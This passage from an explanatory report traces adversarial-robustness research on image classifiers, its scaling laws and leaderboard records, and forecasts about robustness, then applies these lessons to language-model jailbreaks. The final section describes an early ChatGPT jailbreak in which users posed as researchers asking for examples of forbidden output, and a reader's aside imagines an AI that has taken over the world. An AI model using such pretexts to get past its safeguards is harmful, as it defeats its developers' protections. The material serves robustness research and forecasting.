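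The experiments mattered for the forecasts because, as FAR.AI wrote in 2023, people working on AI safety had often assumed that robustness would come naturally as systems became more capable. That would be sensible if adversarial examples came from overfitting or from noise in the training data, since better models suffer less from both. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical study, concludes from the experiments that overfitting and noise cannot be the whole explanation, because the brittle features also predict the labels of new pictures. A developer who pursues only accuracy therefore has no reason to remove those features.

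Ilyas and colleagues claimed that unless training explicitly discourages these features, "adversarial vulnerability will remain an issue". They did not claim that the problem was insoluble, and adversarial training does reduce a network's reliance on such features. Nothing built into a network makes it rely on the patterns that people use, so they concluded that developers would have to add human preferences to the training.

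## More data and larger models, 2018 to 2026

Adversarial training held up in the re-tests, but networks trained this way still mislabelled more than half of the attacked CIFAR-10 images. One hopeful explanation was that the method was sound and only needed more training images or larger networks. Over the next six years, more images, larger networks and better training raised the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 44% to about 74%. About three quarters of that gain came by the end of 2020, and later gains required far more computing.

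### The case for more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, argued that CIFAR-10 might be too small to train a robust classifier. An adversarially trained network labelled its training pictures almost perfectly even under attack, but only 47% of attacked test pictures correctly. Its accuracy on clean test pictures was about 87%, so the overfitting mainly affected robustness. On MNIST, the same kind of training gave about 90% robust accuracy, with little difference between training and test pictures. Most earlier work had assumed that a data set large enough for accuracy was also large enough for robustness.

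To show that the two needs can differ, they analysed an artificial task with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each picture is a list of d numbers,

x = y·θ + noise,

where θ is the average picture of the first class and its numbers have a typical size of 1. The noise comes from a bell curve whose standard deviation is a constant times d^(1/4), so it can drown any single number. With one training example, a simple linear classifier still labels at least 99% of new pictures correctly. If an attacker may change every number by up to ε, the number of examples a learner needs lies between

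c₁ · ε²√d / log d and c₂ · ε²√d,

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. Below the lower figure, every possible learning algorithm does about as badly under attack as tossing a coin. Schmidt and colleagues wrote that "no amount of algorithmic ingenuity" could get round this.

An example shows why robustness requires more data. The classifier in the proof uses the average of its training examples as its weights, or the example itself if it has only one. Suppose d is 10,000, every number in θ is 1 or −1, the noise has a standard deviation of 5, and ε is 0.5. With one training example, a new picture of the first class scores about 10,000, give or take 2,500, so the classifier almost never errs. An attacker moves every number in the picture by ε against the sign of its weight, as in the linearity argument of 2014, which lowers the score by ε times the total size of the weights. Those weights are mostly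 noise, with an average size of about 4, so the score drops by about 20,000 and the label flips. Averaging 25 examples cuts the noise in each weight from 5 to 1. The attack then lowers the score by only about 5,800, which leaves it safely positive. A robust classifier therefore exists for this problem, but the learner needs more than one example to find it.

The factor √d is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 388 for an ImageNet picture. These figures assume data that follow bell curves around an average, which photographs do not, so they don't estimate how much more data real classifiers need. A second artificial task showed that the type of data matters. In this task, every number is either 1 or −1, as MNIST pixels nearly are. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust, but a classifier that first rounds each number to 1 or −1 does not. Adding such a threshold to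 real MNIST networks also sharply reduced the number of pictures they needed to become robust. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did as the training set grew.

This diagnosis was encouraging because researchers know how to collect more images. But the theorem gives only the minimum amount of data needed for robustness, and having that much does not guarantee success. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) even argued that extra data can widen the difference between robust and ordinary models.

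### How AutoAttack made scores comparable

In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack, which became a common test in later work. It runs four attacks that need no tuning by the user, and a classifier counts as robust on an image only if all four fail.

Two of the four are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One of them raises the ordinary training loss. The other works, in outline, on the ratio

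(z_y − largest wrong-class score) / (highest score − third-highest score),

where z_y is the score of the correct class. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged, so the overconfidence that had hidden the gradients of distilled networks does not hide this one. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses into a chosen wrong class. The fourth, Square, uses no gradients at all and tries random square patches, which helps to expose defences that merely obstruct gradients. On soundly trained networks the last two often add nothing. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that on its models they found no failures beyond those that the two PGD versions had already found.

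RobustBench lists each model's AutoAttack score beside its best known robust accuracy, which is lower if someone has found a better attack. Forecasters in 2021 also used this benchmark. The early adversarially trained models kept most of their robustness under AutoAttack. The network of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.0%, down from the 45.8% they first reported, and TRADES scores 53.1%, down from 56.6%. All robust accuracies below are for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 and come from RobustBench unless another source is named.

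### Unlabelled photographs and synthetic pictures

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 labelled training pictures. In 2019, Carmon and colleagues, in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, and Uesato and colleagues, in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, tried adding unlabelled photographs. An ordinary network can predict the missing labels well because accuracy needs less data than robustness, and the stability term in TRADES does not need labels.

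Uesato's team reached 56.0% robust accuracy and Carmon's reached 59.5%. Carmon's result was more than six points above that of TRADES, which used a slightly larger network and no extra images. Carmon's model also had higher clean accuracy, at 89.7% compared with 84.9% for TRADES. The trade-off between accuracy and robustness had therefore been partly due to a shortage of data.

In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), Gowal and colleagues trained the same large network with and without outside photographs. The photographs raised its robust accuracy from 57.1% to 65.9% and its clean accuracy from 85.3% to 91.1%.

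From 2021, researchers increasingly generated the extra pictures. The most successful source has been the diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into a realistic picture through many small corrections. The table shows four results for WideResNet-28-10, a network design with 28 layers, each ten times the standard width.

| Extra training pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
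| Unlabelled photographs (Carmon and colleagues, 2019) | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 1 million synthetic (Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) | 87.3% | 60.7% |
| 100 million synthetic (Gowal and colleagues, 2021) | 87.5% | 63.4% |
| 20 million synthetic, better generator (Wang and colleagues, 2023) | 92.4% | 67.3% |

In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang and colleagues used a fifth as many synthetic pictures as Gowal's team and scored four points higher. The main reason was that they generated the pictures with a better diffusion model, though other training details also differed. Past a certain number of pictures, realism seems to matter more than quantity.

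It is odd that this works, since such generators typically learn from the same 50,000 pictures as the classifier. RobustBench does not count their output as extra data, and synthetic pictures are not the independent examples that the theorem describes. They probably help because during adversarial training the network memorises a small set of pictures before it has learned everything useful from them, and a generator can supply more variations than the network can memorise.

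A 2025 experiment supports this reading. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues varied the share of synthetic images in the training data while keeping training length fixed. Their network reached 56.9% robust accuracy against a 40-step PGD attack with only real images, 71.3% with an even mix, and 73.6% with only synthetic images. The best result, 73.8%, came from a mix that was 90% synthetic.

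Some researchers have instead used diffusion models to clean up a suspicious picture before a classifier labels it, much as PixelDefend had tried to do. This has worked much less well than adversarial training. *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) compares two such purification methods in white-box tests on CIFAR-10. The better one kept 46.8% or 51.1% accuracy, depending on the classifier behind it, while the best adversarially trained models kept 63.4% and 66.6%.

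The record supports the idea that a lack of data limited robustness. The best model on the list trained without added images of any kind scores 58.1%, about 14 points above the network of Mądry and colleagues. The best model trained with synthetic images scores nearly 16 points higher still, though it is also larger and was trained for longer.

### Larger networks

Mądry and colleagues had expected larger networks to help because keeping every picture at a distance from the wrong class takes a more complicated boundary than merely separating the pictures. In their experiments on MNIST, the smallest networks learned nothing useful when trained against PGD, while larger ones did well. On CIFAR-10, however, making the layers ten times wider raised clean accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3% but robust accuracy only from 43.7% to 45.8%.

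In 2019 Cihang Xie and Alan Yuille reported that adversarial robustness on ImageNet kept improving as they deepened a network to 638 layers, well beyond the depth at which accuracy on ordinary images stops improving much.

The later leaderboard entries suggest that larger networks improve robustness mainly when there are enough training images. Each row of the next table compares two networks that one team trained with the same method. The larger network, WideResNet-70-16, has 267 million weights, about six to seven times as many as the smaller one.

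| Team | Extra pictures | Smaller network | Larger network | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAS-AT (2022) | None | 56.3% | 57.6% | 1.3 points |
| Gowal and colleagues (2020) | Outside photographs | 62.8% | 65.9% | 3.1 points |
| Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) | 1 million synthetic | 60.7% | 64.2% | 3.5 points |
| Gowal and colleagues (2021) | 100 million synthetic | 63.4% | 66.1% | 2.7 points |

Even the best of these gains is modest for a network seven times the size. Some teams trained networks that were too large for their data. Bartoldson and colleagues used as much computing as Wang's team had used on its 267-million-weight network, but trained a 79-million-weight network on more images. The smaller network scored 71.6%, compared with 70.7% for the larger one.

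Architecture has mattered less than data. Peng and colleagues redesigned the WideResNet in 2023 and gained 0.4 points. Wu and colleagues replaced it with a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and learns how each patch relates to the others. Their mid-sized transformer scored 71.3%, again slightly more than Wang's network, with a third of the weights. A larger transformer trained five times as long reached 75.0% robust and 95.8% clean accuracy.

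### The record year by year

The table shows the best known robust accuracy on RobustBench at the end of each year, with models dated by publication.

| Year | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Record holder | Extra pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.0% | 87.1% | Mądry and colleagues | None |
| 2019 | 59.5% | 89.7% | Carmon and colleagues | Unlabelled photographs |
| 2020 | 65.9% | 91.1% | Gowal and colleagues | Outside photographs |
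| 2021 | 66.6% | 92.2% | Rebuffi and colleagues | Outside photographs |
| 2022 | 66.6% | 92.2% | Unchanged | |
| 2023 | 71.1% | 93.3% | Peng and colleagues | 50 million synthetic |
| 2024 | 73.7% | 93.7% | Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million synthetic |
| 2025 | 73.7% | 93.7% | Unchanged | |
| 2026 (April) | 73.7% | 93.7% | Unchanged | |

The record holder's robustness gap shrank from 43 points to 20. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed Bartoldson and colleagues' network as first on CIFAR-10.

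Wu and colleagues report a higher score, 75.0%, for their transformer, but it comes from their own AutoAttack run, and the April 2026 leaderboard does not include it. The figure is plausible because they trained the model with ordinary TRADES, which rarely produces inflated AutoAttack scores. However, it lacks the outside testing that listed models can attract.

MeanSparse, the 2024 method whose score fell from 75.3% to 73.1% under adaptive attack, takes a network someone else has already trained and suppresses small variations in its internal signals. The attack bypassed this step when computing gradients, and the resulting score was below the 73.7% of the base network alone. A version built on Peng's network fell from 72.1% to 68.9%, below that network's own 71.1%. On CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes, another version fell from 44.8% to 42.3%, below its base network's 42.7%.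 The base networks, which were adversarially trained, kept their scores in all three cases.

Harder data sets are further from a solution. The CIFAR-100 record on the leaderboard was 42.7% robust accuracy, with a clean accuracy of 75.2%, and Wu and colleagues report 44.1% robust accuracy for their transformer. On ImageNet the usual perturbation budget is half as large, and far fewer teams compete, probably because adversarial training on large photographs takes a lot of computation. Bunzel counts 30 defended ImageNet models on RobustBench, compared with 98 for CIFAR-10. Transformers led the ImageNet list before they did well on CIFAR-10, which Wu and colleagues attribute to ImageNet having more images.

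### A scaling law for robustness

Bartoldson and colleagues then asked how far this recipe could go. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, with 6 to 316 million weights, mostly on 5 to 100 million synthetic pictures from seven generators of different quality. They then fitted a formula of the kind that language-model developers use to plan training runs:

L = A/N^0.24 + B/D^0.23 + E.

L is the loss on the test set under attack, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data set grow. The third term, E, is the loss that remains however large they become. With perfectly realistic synthetic images, the fitted values are A = 6.69, B = 9.89 and E = 0.48.

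Less realistic pictures raise the floor. The team measured realism by FID, a standard score that compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, with 0 as a perfect match. At an FID of F, the floor becomes E · (1 + F)^0.16 and B becomes B · (1 + F)^−0.28. Their best generator had an FID of 1.65, which raises the floor from 0.48 to 0.56. A straight line fitted to their results turns loss into accuracy:

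robust accuracy ≈ 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L.

Their record network had 366 million weights and was trained on 500 million synthetic images, some of them more than once. The formula gives a loss of 0.06 + 0.075 + 0.56, or about 0.695, and a robust accuracy of 73.7%, while AutoAttack measured 73.71%. The team fitted the formula to an attack that needs less compute and usually gives scores about a point higher, so the prediction should have been about a point above AutoAttack's result. Still, the match shows that the formula works slightly beyond the data used to fit it.

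If model size (N) and the amount of training data (D) grow without limit and the training images are perfect, only the term E remains, and accuracy levels off at 89.8%, the predicted plateau near 90%. With images from the best existing generator, the predicted ceiling is about 84%.

Accuracy approaches either ceiling very slowly. The next table shows what the formula gives for larger computing budgets, split as efficiently as possible between network size and data. A budget of 1 is roughly what the record network needed.

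| Computing budget | Best existing pictures | Perfect pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 78% |
| 10 | 76% | 81% |
| 100 | 78% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 79% | 85% |
| 10,000 | 80% | 86% |

Perfect images would thus help more than a hundredfold increase in computing. Without them, the formula implies that reaching 80% would take several thousand times as much computing as the record network used.

Training at this level already takes a lot of computation. An ordinary training step takes about as much as three forward passes, each of which runs an image through the network once. A step of adversarial training with ten PGD steps takes about as much as 27 forward passes, mostly because it has to compute a new attack for every image. The record network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train.

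Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, even with unlimited perfect data. That is about 3,000 years of work for 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. Their fitted constants imply a network of roughly three trillion weights trained on about 45 trillion images. They conclude that progress needs better algorithms and architectures, and that scale alone will not be enough. Debenedetti and colleagues made a similar point in the title of a smaller study from about the same time, *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023).

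### How much the extrapolation can bear

The team trained hundreds of networks, and the formula predicted the results of training on images from two generators that the team had not used to fit it. It is therefore a good guide to what a tenfold increase in computing would achieve, and perhaps a hundredfold one. But the figure of 10³⁰ is almost nine orders of magnitude beyond the largest run.

Near a ceiling, small errors in the formula produce enormous differences in the estimated compute. With the fitted constants, reaching 89% takes about a thousand times as much compute as reaching 88%. The figure of 10³⁰ shows that scaling alone is hopeless as a route to human-level robustness, but it is not a reliable estimate of the compute required.

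The ceiling also depends on which of the team's three formulas is used. One has no floor on the loss, so it cannot predict a plateau. The other two have floors of 0.52 and 0.48, which put the limit with perfect pictures at about 87% and 90%. All three predict that gains become slow. For a budget of 10²⁵ operations and pictures from one of the better existing generators, they predict losses that correspond to accuracies of about 88%, 80% and 79%.

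The formula's exponents come only from WideResNets trained with TRADES on synthetic CIFAR-10 images, and a better architecture or training method could have different exponents. Bartoldson and colleagues say others should test the pattern on transformers and other data sets.

### What people see in the attacked pictures

A limit below 100% might be an artefact of the formula, or it might mean that some attacked pictures have no right answer. To find out which, three team members and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, each labelled the 2,629 attacked pictures that the record network had got wrong.

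On average, the three people labelled about 64% of these pictures correctly. If they would also have labelled the other 7,371 attacked pictures correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.5%. This is close to the formula's 89.8%, and the team presents the two results as supporting each other.

The team then counted the pictures that the attack had spoiled. They accepted a picture as valid if at least two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. They found 727 invalid pictures, or 7.3% of the test set. For 39% of these, most participants gave the same wrong answer as the network. The attack had, for example, made a horse look like a dog. The rest did not clearly show anything.

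Part of the human error had nothing to do with the attack. Accuracy on the altered pictures was about a quarter lower than on the originals, which implies that participants also mislabelled more than a tenth of the originals. The photographs are tiny and blurry, and the network tends to fail on the difficult ones. A human score of 90.5% therefore does not mean that the attack spoiled nearly 10% of the pictures.

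Removing the invalid pictures raises the record network's score from 73.7% to 79.5% and the human estimate from 90.5% to 96.5%. The gap stays at 17 points, so the invalid pictures lower networks' measured accuracy but do not make them look worse relative to humans.

Three colleagues are enough to establish that some attacked pictures no longer match their labels, since anyone can look at the pictures and check, but too few to estimate the human score to within a few points. The estimate also assumes that people would make no mistakes on the 7,371 pictures they never saw, which is generous. On the other hand, the participants had no special training, which may have lowered their score. The attack searched for changes that would fool one particular network, not the participants. If it could search for changes that fool a particular person, that person's score would presumably be lower.

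The ceiling may therefore change as networks improve. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks computed on robust networks fooled people more often than attacks computed on ordinary ones. A network that classified pictures exactly as people do would misclassify only the pictures that people misclassify, but an attack on it would find more of them, so the share of invalid pictures could exceed 7.3%.

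### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Nobody has come near enough to 90% to test the predicted ceiling, so newer results can only test the prediction of slow progress towards it. The results from Wu and colleagues' transformer fit that prediction fairly well. Moving from their mid-sized to their large transformer and from 2,000 to 10,000 training passes raised robust accuracy from 71.3% to 75.0%. Changing the architecture put their score 1.3 points above the 2024 record, which agrees with the view that better designs help somewhat, but the gap to 90% is almost as large as before.

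Researchers are still finding small gains in methods that use little compute. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, published in November 2026, studies fast adversarial training, which replaces the multi-step attack with one that needs much less compute. This kind of training sometimes collapses without warning, and the paper's starting method did so in half of its runs. A safeguard prevented collapse in all four test runs, and a small network reached 50.5% robust accuracy, 0.46 points above the best earlier fast method. That result is also six points above the network of Mądry and colleagues, which was much larger and took more compute to train. The compute needed for a given level of robustness has therefore fallen, even though the record has barely moved.

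The CIFAR-10 leaderboard has been flat since 2024, partly because new entries stopped. None of the 98 defended CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's count dates from after 2024. With so few challengers, the flat record is weak evidence that the method has reached its limit. The record also stood still from 2021 until 2023, when better generators raised it by more than four points. The scaling formula predicts further gains above 74%, though each additional point requires much more compute than the last. "Slow gains with rising compute" therefore describes the present state of CIFAR-10 more accurately than "plateau", which fits only the predicted limit between about 84% and 90% that no network has approached.

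## Forecasts with numbers attached, 2021 to 2025

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, offered forecasters prizes for accurately predicting the best results over the next four years on several AI benchmarks, including robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The forecasts included a measure, a date and a probability for each possible result, which nearly all the hopes of 2014 to 2019 had lacked. The forecast for June 2022 was slightly too optimistic. The forecasters expected a robust accuracy of 70.4%, and the best result by then was 66.6%.

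### The Hypermind contest

Steinhardt's research group ran the contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. The other three benchmarks measured AI systems' performance without adversarial attacks. MATH contains problems from mathematics competitions, MMLU contains multiple-choice exams from high-school to professional level, and Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise what is happening in videos. Forecasters predicted the highest accuracy any system would reach by 30 June in each year from 2022 to 2025. Two further questions were about the use of computing power.

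For each date, forecasters entered a probability distribution. Hypermind typically pays by a proper scoring rule, under which people earn the most on average by reporting what they believe. The prizes totaled $30,000 across the six questions, from $3,000 for the 2022 results to $12,000 for the 2025 results. If the 2022 prize money were split evenly among the questions, the robustness forecast would get $500. Steinhardt estimated that 60 to 70 people took part and that they earned about $20 per forecast on average. He later wondered whether that was enough to make them try hard.

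The table compares the crowd's central forecasts for June 2022 with the results. A 90% interval is the range that the forecasters thought had a 90% chance of containing the result.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Difference | Inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 points | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 points | No |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 points | Yes |
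| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 points | Yes |

Robustness was the only one of the four benchmarks to fall short of the forecast. The result was towards the low end of the forecasters' distribution, but in a range to which they had given a reasonable probability. The record had stood at 66.6% since 2021, and the forecasters had expected it to rise by almost four points, but it rose little or not at all.

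If forecasters choose their 90% intervals well, about one result in ten should fall outside them. The chance that two or more of four results fall outside is about 5% if the errors are independent. These errors probably were not independent, since language models set the records on both MATH and MMLU and a single surprise about them could cause both misses. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution people could enter on some questions. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that his MMLU interval would have contained the result without this limit. He did not think his MATH interval would have.

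### The miss in proportion

The errors on robustness and on video recognition were of similar size and in opposite directions. The error on MATH was much larger. In 2021 the crowd had expected accuracy on MATH to reach 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, so the result of June 2022 came almost three years early. Steinhardt had found even the 2025 figure surprisingly high. On robustness, Wang and colleagues reached 70.7% in early 2023, so the level forecast for June 2022 was reached less than a year late.

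The statement that only robustness fell short also depends on an accident of timing, because it compares four benchmarks on a single date. The 50.3% on MATH came from Minerva, a language model that Google released on the day the 2022 forecasts came due. The previous record was about 7%. If Google had released Minerva a day later, MATH would have ended the first round nearly six points below its forecast, a larger shortfall than the one on robustness. The crowd still badly underestimated progress on MATH, since the best accuracy by June 2023 was 69.6%, more than three times the 21% they had forecast.

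Robust accuracy also rises in jumps separated by long flat stretches. A forecast that comes due during a flat stretch looks too optimistic, but might have looked accurate a few months later.

The record for robust accuracy was between 70.7% and 71.1% in June 2023, and 73.7% in June 2025. If robust accuracy had reached 70.4% on time and then kept rising by 3.8 points a year, the pace expected for the first year, it would have been about 82% by June 2025. That figure is an extrapolation and not the crowd's own forecast for 2025, but it gives an idea of how much slower the actual progress was.

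Steinhardt's 2023 review covered only MATH and MMLU, which he considered the most notable of the four, and did not score robustness. He compared newer forecasts from several groups, including his own, and ranked Hypermind's last. Hypermind's forecasters had again predicted far too low a score on MMLU, even though they had seen the previous year's surprise. This is a reason to treat the 2021 forecasts as the views of one crowd, with small prizes and awkward software, rather than as the best anyone could have made.

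In the forecasts he published in 2021, Lifland expected slower progress than the crowd on every question about the speed of progress, including the one on robustness. His greater pessimism was right for CIFAR-10 but wrong for MATH and MMLU. In his *Personal forecasting retrospective* (2022), he reports that he came 70th of 146 forecasters in the 2022 round, slightly above average despite two bad misses. Someone who expected AI in general to advance slowly would have done well on the robustness question without knowing anything specific about robustness.

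### The result as evidence that safety lags

Steinhardt found the shortfall somewhat worrying because it suggested that machine-learning capabilities were advancing quickly while safety properties were advancing slowly. The result came up again in a commentary on the AI forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* describes this 2022 study, in which 169 subject experts and superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records) made predictions about threats to humanity. The commentary noted that forecasters in the Hypermind contest had underestimated progress on most benchmarks and overestimated it on the only one related to safety, and called this an isolated but illustrative data point.

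This argument claims both that forecasters expect too much of safety research and that the research progresses slowly. The contest offers very little support for the claim about forecasters. An unbiased crowd would overestimate progress on a given safety benchmark about half the time. If exactly one of the four benchmarks was going to fall short, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the robustness benchmark by luck alone.

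Forecasters may also have expected too much progress outside safety. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* looked at 259 AI questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, using the crowd's prediction a quarter of the way through each question's life. It found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected more AI progress than occurred. Lifland cited this finding when a reader suggested that the surprises on MATH and MMLU meant human-level AI would come sooner than expected. He thought those two benchmarks were more relevant than the average Metaculus question, but not enough to outweigh the earlier evidence by much. The same caution applies to robustness because there was only one benchmark for it.

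The claim that progress is slow has better support, mostly from the leaderboard rather than the contest. Between the end of 2021 and the end of 2025, the CIFAR-10 record rose from 66.6% to 73.7%. Accuracy on MATH rose from 6.9% to 69.6% in about two years. Percentage points on different tests are not equivalent, and a benchmark that starts near zero has more room to rise, but these caveats don't easily explain such a large difference in pace.

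Whether robustness is falling behind also depends on what it is compared with. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, FAR.AI suggested comparing the history of robust accuracy with that of clean accuracy on the same kind of task. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was lower throughout but was catching up. From 2018 to 2024, the record holder's robust accuracy rose by about 30 points, while its clean accuracy, already close to its maximum, rose by about seven. Robustness falls further behind only when compared with newer abilities, such as solving competition problems.

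Research effort is another part of the explanation. Lifland attributed his errors on MATH and MMLU partly to the surge of interest in language models after GPT-3, OpenAI's large 2020 model, which led researchers to make many easy improvements quickly. Small image classifiers attracted no comparable surge. A slow rise on CIFAR-10 could mean that robustness is hard, that few people with large computing budgets were working on it, or both. We cannot tell which from the size of a forecasting error.

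CIFAR-10 robustness is also a debatable proxy for safety in general. It measures resistance to changes of at most 8/255 per pixel in tiny photographs. Knowing whether the figure is 67% or 70% helps only a little in judging whether AI systems will resist manipulation or follow their developers' intentions.

### A date for unrestricted attacks

Metaculus' *When will image recognition be made robust against unrestricted adversaries?* (2019) collected forecasts of when the problem would be solved, whereas the Hypermind contest was about how high a score would rise. The question opened in March 2019 and is one of the few attempts from that period to forecast a solution numerically. After 78 people had made forecasts, the median date was 21 September 2026. They gave a 25% chance of success by August 2024, a 75% chance by late July 2029, and a 16.8% chance that it would come after December 2030,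 if at all.

An unrestricted adversary is not limited to making small changes to an existing picture. *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) had announced a contest at Google six months earlier that allows such attacks. Defenders build a classifier that tells birds from bicycles. Attackers may submit any picture of either, including new photographs, computer-generated images and composites, and a panel of people labels each one. An attacker breaks the defence with, for example, a picture that the whole panel labels a bicycle and the classifier confidently labels a bird.

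Brown and Olsson made the task as easy as they could for the defender. It has only two classes, the organisers discard pictures that people find ambiguous, and the classifier loses only if it makes a confident mistake, though a single one is enough. A CIFAR-10 network can lead the leaderboard while failing on more than a quarter of attacked pictures, so progress on that leaderboard does not bring classifiers close to this standard.

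The median date, September 2026, has now passed. In 2026 Salvatore and colleagues still described neural networks as nowhere near as robust as human vision, which suggests that the crowd was too hopeful, at least about the earlier dates. The crowd put half of its probability after the median, so this does not refute the forecast. But it also gave more than an 80% chance of success by the end of 2030, which now looks high because progress has been so slow even on the much easier version of the problem.

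### FAR.AI's probabilities

In March 2023, researchers at FAR.AI gave what they called subjective probabilities for solving robustness in AI systems generally. They put a 20% chance on a solution before transformative AI (AI powerful enough to reshape the world economy), 45% on a solution after it, and 35% on no solution ever. These figures imply a 65% chance of an eventual solution, and about a 56% chance if the problem is still unsolved when transformative AI arrives.

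These forecasts are more optimistic than they would be under a strict definition of "solved". FAR.AI counts robustness as solved if nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, and describes this as a low bar. Under this definition, attackers could still permanently trick a system into giving them 10% more in every trade. They could even divert most of its resources for a while, as long as the harm was not permanent and they eventually ran out of tricks. The problem could therefore count as solved while image classifiers still misread many altered pictures.

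The researchers hoped an early solution might come from a new algorithmic idea or from gradual improvement as systems become more capable. Training on large, general image collections before the main task, for example, does make classifiers more robust. They also considered that present systems may be vulnerable because they only imitate intelligence. If so, truly intelligent systems might not be vulnerable, but they would probably be decades away. The researchers thought that anyone who expects transformative AI soon should consider an early solution unlikely, because the previous decade of research had achieved so little.

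FAR.AI gave the highest probability to a solution after transformative AI because far more money and effort would then be available. Once much of the economy depends on vulnerable systems, spending on robustness could match all present spending on information security, and AI systems could do part of the research. Attackers would benefit from the same advances, so the argument needs a reason to expect defenders to gain more. FAR.AI bases its reason on the history of cryptography. Codebreakers kept up with codemakers for decades, and the DES cipher of 1975 was broken in 1999, but its successor AES, adopted in 2001, has withstood intense study. A robust design might likewise be hard to find and then very hard to break. The analogy shows that such a shift can happen, but cipher designers can choose their mathematics freely, whereas a classifier has to handle whatever the world contains.

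The first argument for "never" is that progress in machine learning helps attackers as well as defenders, so the systems of 2040 might resist the attacks of 2020 and still fail against those of 2040. The researchers also argue that human intelligence does not make people immune to manipulation, and mention cult members who have lost their possessions, freedom or lives. But they note that perfect robustness is possible in narrow settings such as noughts and crosses, which a program can play without ever losing.

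One reader objected that if solving robustness means that nobody exploits AI systems catastrophically, then preventing anyone from trying would also count. For instance, an AI that had taken over the world would have no one left to exploit it. The reader argued that the forecast depends heavily on the difference between "cannot be exploited" and "will not be exploited". FAR.AI's own discussion suggests that it meant "cannot", because it treats deterrence, in which attackers hold back for fear of retaliation, as something that might emerge if robustness is *never* solved. But the written definition does not make this clear, so two people could agree that no catastrophic exploitation was happening and still disagree about whether the problem had been solved.

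Nobody can score these probabilities yet, because they have no calendar date and there is no agreed test for the event that separates the first two cases. Waiting can't confirm the "never" forecast, though a solution could disprove it. Even a clear outcome would be weak evidence about the forecasters' judgement, since an event with a 20% chance should happen one time in five and this forecast can be resolved only once. The Hypermind question was much narrower, and it could be scored within a year because it specified a benchmark, a perturbation budget and a date.

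## What the image record implied for language models

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and users soon found ways around its restrictions. In one early method, people claimed to be researchers studying harmful output and asked the model for examples of what it should not say.

A language model continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train chat models further, partly on human ratings of their answers, to follow instructions and refuse some requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets such a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Like an adversarial example, it is designed to make a trained network fail. In January 2023 there was no long record of defences against jailbreaks, so a forecaster had to rely on the record for image classifiers.

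### Five predictions

The image record supported five predictions that later results could test.

| Prediction | Basis at the end of 2022 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Most new defences will fall to adaptive attacks | Three studies broke about 30 of 32 image defences | Most defences keep their published scores after outside experts attack them |
| Scale alone will help slowly | On CIFAR-10, networks six to seven times larger gained 1.3 to 3.5 points of robust accuracy | Larger models become much harder to jailbreak without better safety training |
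| Training against known attacks will not cover new kinds | Networks trained on one-step attacks failed against multi-step ones | A model trained on one family of jailbreaks also resists families invented later |
| Robustness will cost usefulness | Adversarial training cut clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.2% to 87.3% | A well-defended model handles harmless requests as well as an undefended one |
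| Attacks will become more expensive before they become impossible | The better defences forced attackers to make larger changes or search for longer | Attacks stay cheap for years, or one defence suddenly stops them all |

There was little evidence on how scale affects robustness. In March 2023, FAR.AI wrote in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* that it knew of no quantitative scaling law for robustness. It suggested comparing how fast robustness and capability improve with scale to tell whether the gap between them will widen or close.

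Under the prediction about attackers' effort, a language model could become much safer in practice without ever becoming immune to attack. FAR.AI pointed to ordinary software, where major operating systems almost certainly still contain serious flaws, but most attackers can't find one. Machine-learning systems, by contrast, were often alarmingly easy to exploit.

### How likely the next defence was to fall

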